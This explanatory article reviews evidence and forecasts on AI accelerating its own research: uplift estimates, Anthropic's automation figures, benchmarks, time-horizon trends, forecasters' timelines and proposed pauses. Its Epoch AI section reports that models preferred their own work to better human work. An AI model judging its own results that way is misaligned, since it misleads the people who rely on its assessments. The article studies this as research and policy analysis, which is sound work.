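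| Overall pace due to AI | Software's share of past progress | Software speed-up needed | Uplift, labour weight 1/2 | Uplift, labour weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 1/2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 1.8 | 2/3 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 1.4 | 1/2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

Finally, Cotra allows for diminishing returns. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at the new pace. She reasons that after several months of faster progress, the uplift must be above the initial range of 4 to 9, and she settles on about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

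The last step may be more demanding than her rounding suggests. Suppose research effort used to triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and that this was just enough to keep software improving at its usual rate. To keep it improving 2.5 times as fast, effort would have to grow by a factor of $3^{2.5}$, or about 16, each year. Extra staff and chips still provide a factor of 3, so AI has to provide a further factor of about 5.2. Because labour has a weight of only one half in research effort, the uplift has to grow by the square of that factor, or 27-fold, in a year. Starting at 6.3, it would have to reach 14 after three months, 32 after six months and about 170 after a year.

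A tenfold uplift could therefore sustain this pace for only about two months. If AI has been driving the acceleration for longer than that, one explanation is that good ideas are running out more slowly than assumed in this calculation, which would make further acceleration easier. The other is that hiring and extra chips have contributed more than Cotra allows for, in which case AI's own contribution is smaller than it looks.

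Her result is also relevant to the dispute about experiment compute. If labour and compute start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the pace of software progress. A speedup of 2.5 or more from labour alone would rule out a limit that low. But METR's published conclusion concerns training computation, and Anthropic may also have been giving more of its chips to experiments.

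Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Having ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way. She notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, close to her estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because reasonable inputs to her method could give anything from about 3 to more than 20, and the staff reports come from a very loose poll.

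### What the companies say about automation

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its work AI now does. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. Before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. In one of these tasks, Claude had to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

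A more direct measure of automation is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which had reached 26 per cent at Anthropic by August 2026. If this share refers to working time, and AI did that work instantly but left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law would give an uplift of only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35. An uplift near ten would therefore have to come mostly from AI speeding up the other 74 per cent, where people are still closely involved.

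OpenAI's figures also suggest that automation is far from complete, since its researchers' use of AI has grown much faster than the number of experiments they run. People there still choose which ideas to pursue.

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a December 2025 blog post, described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. Nobody has published an assessment of OpenAI like METR's of Anthropic, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's progress has sped up by a similar amount.

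### Why lines of code and staff surveys mislead

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. When code takes less work to write, people also consider different jobs worth doing. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not save the company four years of research.

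The figure still has some value as evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eightfold code output implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He uses standard economic models and assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is the obvious weak point, since in late 2025 many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code, although by mid-2026 they considered the two roughly equal.

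Survey estimates of how much AI helps researchers may be too high, and they depend on what the survey asks. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense if AI speeds people up most on tasks of little value.

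Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The direction is probably right, but the size is less certain because people find it hard to imagine how they would have done the same job without AI. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

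The estimate of 12 comes from an even less careful method. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff voted in informal polls by adding emoji to Slack messages. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer would describe how quickly people do their own work, and an experiment that takes one afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips. Models could therefore improve only twice as fast even with an uplift of 12, as Cotra's calculation shows.

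### Research with a fixed goal

Tests can avoid these problems by measuring what AI systems do. The results are most impressive when someone has already defined success.

Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to take code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test resembles real research in that the model has to make a guess, run the code, time it and try again, but here every attempt gets an immediate and reliable score.

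The code in Anthropic's test also has a lot of room for improvement, since a person can make it four times as fast within a day. The code in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is harder to improve because people have been working on it for a long time. METR's *Notes* include an April 2026 study that classifies human and agent contributions to the speedrun, to find out what can be learned from such contests about the acceleration of AI research. In the NanoGPT experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the agents soon almost stopped making progress. Large companies have also optimised their training code heavily, so the speedrun may be a better guide than the 52-fold result to how much agents can improve that code.

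An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 covered more of the research process. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation.

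The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings. But they spent about ten times as many hours as the two people would have worked in an ordinary week, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Such failures limit how much a company gains from agents that excel at small experiments.

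Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the work's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic has the same difficulty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated and could no longer measure how much further models have to go.

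Counting real discoveries would avoid the need for artificial tasks. In an August 2026 study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. In security, AI can produce discoveries in large numbers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. As with the coding tests, though, a program can often confirm a vulnerability once somebody has found it. Counts also give major and minor ideas the same weight, but progress in AI has depended partly on a few very important ideas.

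### Choosing experiments and recognising what matters

Research judgement means choosing good questions, picking experiments that will answer them and interpreting the results. Sceptics such as Lambert expect this to remain a human strength for some time. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems have become good at choosing the next experiment but are still poor at some other parts of research judgement.

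Anthropic tested models on 129 moments from real work sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. In a typical session, the researcher was trying to find out why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. Each model saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

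Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages do not show that Mythos has better judgement than they do. The judge may also have favoured suggestions from another Claude model. A constant bias would not explain why newer models do better than older ones, so the improvement between models is more informative than the scores themselves.

*TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, comes closer to a fair comparison. It separates judgement from coding skill by having the same coding agent run all the experiments. The model or human expert designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, and the score depends on how much experimental compute they need to get a good result. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

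The efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it rose about tenfold in ten months, so the best model at the start was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. *TasteVal* is the strongest evidence against the view that judgement will hold AI research back for long. Choosing better experiments also speeds up research when chips are scarce. If an AI system got 2.3 times as much out of each experiment throughout a company's research, and experiment compute had a weight of one half, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast with the same chips.

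Shadow evaluations test whether an AI system can carry out a whole piece of research. The system works on the question of an unpublished paper, so it can't copy the answer, and the paper's authors compare its version with their own. In a trial with two papers, the authors rejected both AI versions. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, but the result agrees with the experiment Salvaggio cites, in which agents did poorly on questions from unpublished conference papers.

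In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model on several rankings, averaged 82 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. The two are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so the index did not reflect this difference in practical work.

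The models did best on the most clearly defined tasks. Two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias would be a serious problem in an automated laboratory, where AI systems would have to decide which of their own results to build on. It is also a reason to be cautious about tests like Anthropic's, in which one Claude model judges another.

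Models do well when the task provides feedback, even if it leaves them a lot of freedom in how to proceed, but they do worse when they have to work out for themselves what a good result would be. This makes the results above less contradictory than they look. In *TasteVal*, someone has already chosen the problem, and the score shows whether an experiment helped. Epoch AI's staff wanted work they could use, so the model had to notice which finding mattered and leave out what did not. In the shadow evaluations, the authors also judged the finished research as a whole.

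AI research includes both kinds of work. Work on making training methods more efficient gets quick, clear feedback and matters most for a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI mostly analyses trends in AI, so its test may underestimate how well models would do at improving training methods. Deciding whether a new approach deserves a very large training run is much harder to score, and none of these tests measures how well AI would do it.

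### The work people still do

At Anthropic, people still choose which problems to work on, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach is a dead end. They also check much of what AI systems produce. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and it has begun to automate review as well. In a retrospective test, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past skilled engineers and caused failures of the company's chat service.

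Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. It says that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who did little else could direct far more research than before. If direction-setting is 5 per cent of the work and people do it no faster than before, then by Amdahl's law AI can make research labour at most 20 times as productive. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and experiment compute, software progress would be at most about 4.5 times as fast as without AI. If software caused half of past progress, AI as a whole would improve at most about 2.7 times as fast.

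That would be a large change, but only somewhat larger than the one METR thinks has already happened at Anthropic. To fit ten years of progress into one, AI would have to take over most of the judgement still left to people, or help them exercise it much faster. *TasteVal* suggests that AI can already do part of this when someone else has chosen the problem.

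## When forecasters expect full automation, and how fast progress would then be

Within two weeks of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, several forecasters had brought their dates forward, some by years. Some now expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect that to take decades. The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether AI systems that excel at tasks with checkable answers will soon manage the other parts of research.

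### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts three milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

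The superhuman AI researcher is the closest of these to full automation, but it is slightly easier to achieve, since people might still add something to the AI systems' work. Thomas Kwa of METR forecasts 99 per cent automation of AI research. If people did the last 1 per cent at their old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup of research labour to a factor of 100. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks when an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. Others give dates for superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, which would come months to many years after full automation.

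### Extending the time-horizon line

Many of these forecasts have relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continues, horizons will reach 200 hours in the autumn of 2027 and 2,000 hours, a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

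The estimated doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would move the date for reaching a given horizon by only about four months.

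A bigger problem is that nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone moved his forecast about six months earlier.

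*METR Time Horizons* guessed in early 2026 that companies would need models with a horizon of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, to double the pace of their research and development. METR thinks Anthropic's progress had already doubled by October, when the best public models were far below that horizon. Anthropic's internal models are stronger, but going from 27 hours to 1,000 would take about 19 months on the current trend.

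Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. METR's trend is based on tasks with checkable answers, so a model's horizon could rise from 27 hours to 1,000, and keep rising without limit, as the model handled ever longer programming jobs with clear instructions. The model might still be poor at deciding which jobs were worth doing.

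METR's November update also includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations matters more here, because designing evaluations is part of AI research.

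Equal steps along the trend can also represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. This partly supports using the trend at today's horizons, but it can't show what happens with tasks longer than any METR has tried.

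Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how much one noisy estimate can change a forecaster's mind. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95 per cent interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours, from a new set of tasks, is close to her original forecast.

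### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

*AI 2027* (2025) depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would put the same sequence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August they and Brendan Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

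Their median dates moved as follows:

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most striking because it is for a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder target than an automated coder. The August ranges were also very wide. Eli Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

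In August they moved away from time horizons towards uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u_0$, an automated coder requires $u^*$, and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Together they imply a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The growth in Anthropic's staff surveys suggests a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would delay it to spring 2030. The date therefore depends heavily on how much AI already helps, which is hard to measure.

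METR's assessment then implied that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues recalculated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on automated work, and mid-2028 by using self-reported uplift. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

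Most of these methods do not assume that AI speeds up research any further, so a date in 2027 or 2028 is less speculative than it sounds, provided that the recent pace holds and the measures capture what a researcher needs. But several methods rely on data from one company, and the group has not worked out why its model was wrong. Discarding the runs that mispredicted the present improves a forecast only if the remaining runs were right for the right reasons.

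### Whether the speedup compounds

Cotra published a still faster extrapolation the day after METR's assessment. She argues that if AI's speedup of research keeps compounding, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends heavily on how the compounding works.

Suppose that the pace of AI progress has just doubled over twelve months. If it stays constant, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubles again over the next twelve months, that year will bring 2.9 years' worth. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next ones will take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and all of them will fit into a single year. Only this last pattern readily leads from today's models to superintelligence within a year, and one doubling is too little evidence to show which pattern progress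 is following.

Tom Davidson, whose models of retraining and data shortages assume an explosion can happen, reacted more cautiously in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now thinks early automation is much more likely, but an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely. He divides the feedback loop into three links. First, better models add research labour, and they now add much more than he had thought. Second, that labour raises total research effort, also by more than he had thought, though a shortage of chips for experiments could still become a serious limit later. The third link, from research effort to better models, looks only a little stronger to him than before.

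Davidson concludes that whether progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society could not handle. Lifland and colleagues also list a simple model of Davidson's among their methods, because it gives superintelligence in about a year. That result assumes the acceleration that Davidson is undecided about.

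METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also separated the date of automation from the speed of progress afterwards. The pilot study asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. Eighteen people are too few to settle how likely that is, but more forecasts should answer conditional questions like this one, as Davidson and Houlden's simulation does.

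### Other forecasts of early automation

In May 2026, before METR's assessment, Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455* put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, calling this a reluctant view. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30 per cent for 2027 and relied mainly on benchmark trends, including SWE-bench. Maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, so its trend is a weak basis for predicting a date.

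Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, about three months later, he expected it by 2030, as he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He also expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

Patel starts with mathematics, where AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without, as far as anyone can tell, being able to ask deep questions or open up new fields. This limitation matters to mathematicians because they want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel therefore thinks that trying thousands of combinations of existing ideas would help AI research more than it helps mathematics. He mentions a researcher who believes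 that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. The comparison with mathematics works well for experiments that need little compute, but it is weaker for methods that can be tested only in a large training run, because a computer can check a finished proof with little compute.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also finds the shift towards earlier dates reasonable but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

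### Forecasters who expect a later date

Kwa's model, published as a METR note in February 2026, predicts 99 per cent automation in about 2032. It is a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model, so even closely related models can give dates several years apart. Kwa's estimate is also nine months old, and the AI Futures Project's own dates have changed considerably since then.

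Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sets no date for full automation but disputes the evidence for early ones. He compares benchmark-based horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own work. For the same models at 80 per cent success, he estimates that the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier in September 2026, the benchmark trend gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

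A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, which would take 25 months at METR's doubling time. So if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, its low starting point would delay automation by only about two years. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Such slow growth could delay automation much longer, though four months at one company is a short record. Naam discusses the possibilities that Anthropic is far ahead and that some of the tasks were impossible. If many were impossible, even an excellent model might never reach 80 per cent.

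Survey respondents give later dates even for quite modest abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80 per cent success. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. AI can already complete tasks as long as 27 hours with 50 per cent success, so the experts' date looks late. But people who expect this milestone only in 2028 or 2030 are unlikely to expect full automation in 2027.

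Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, which makes Ngo's forecast of no superintelligence for eight years moderate by comparison. When Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025, it found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so past accuracy does not show whom to believe. Erdil and Lifland could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what would follow.

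| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, for METR | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | about 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor | at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Ngo | September 2026 | Superintelligence | not within eight years |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
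| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% for 2027 |

### Which assumptions move the dates

The trends in Clark's benchmarks, METR's time horizons and Anthropic's staff surveys all come from a period when companies regularly retrained their models, bought more and more expert data and kept adding chips. The trends therefore already include the delays from retraining and collecting data. They will continue only if companies can keep increasing these inputs or AI can replace them. For expert data, either spending would have to grow very fast for several more years, or AI systems would have to make good training tasks themselves.

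In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their model so that better software takes effect only after a training run. This lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after automation. In November, its date for full automation was still February 2027, so retraining does not explain why sceptics expect full automation so much later.

Compute matters more, especially for later dates. Cotra assumes that training computation keeps growing at its old rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to slow, and *METR Time Horizons* explains why a slowdown could matter so much. Continuing to add chips at the recent rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. Companies might therefore automate research during the present build-out or, if they don't, need many more years of small efficiency gains. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously will have a fairly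 early median and a very long tail, as Lifland's August forecast did.

Most of the technical disagreements change the forecast date by months. If AI speeds up its own development, the AI Futures Project's date moves from the second half of 2027 to February 2027. Shortening the doubling time of uplift from 5 months to 3.6 changes the date by about six months, and even Naam's 133-fold gap amounts to about two years if growth rates are equal. To forecast the 2040s or later instead of 2027, a forecaster has to believe that progress on checkable tasks will carry over very slowly, or not at all, to the judgement that research also needs. Patel thinks well-defined problems make up so much of AI research that this hardly matters, while Lambert thinks the remaining judgement determines the pace.

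### Delay by choice

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, which has become a less safe assumption. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

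Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a wait alone would limit the loop to between four and six of these generations a year. If a three-month training run had to follow each wait, the limit would be about two. But the company could use its older models to prepare the next run during the wait, so the true number would probably be in between.

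As with a fixed training time, the effect on speed depends on how much each generation improves. To fit ten years of software progress into one year, each generation would have to improve about 6-fold if there were six generations, 16-fold if there were four, or 240-fold if there were two. The wait would therefore make the most extreme speeds much less likely, but it would still be quite possible for the pace to double or triple.

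The limit would also depend on what counts as "much stronger". OpenAI has been releasing models about every two months, many of them only modest improvements. If the rule compared each model only with the one before it, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Regulators could instead compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait. But they would need a measure of research ability that companies could not easily game, and they would have to see models that companies use only internally.

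David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was alleging that rules proposed by a leading company would protect it from competitors. Another objection is that a national rule would not bind developers abroad, who could use the time to catch up.

Lifland and colleagues call for an industrywide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the training recipe soon after an American company built one. A wait of only 60 to 90 days gives evaluators time to find known kinds of danger, but it is unlikely to be long enough for researchers to solve a safety problem they do not yet understand.
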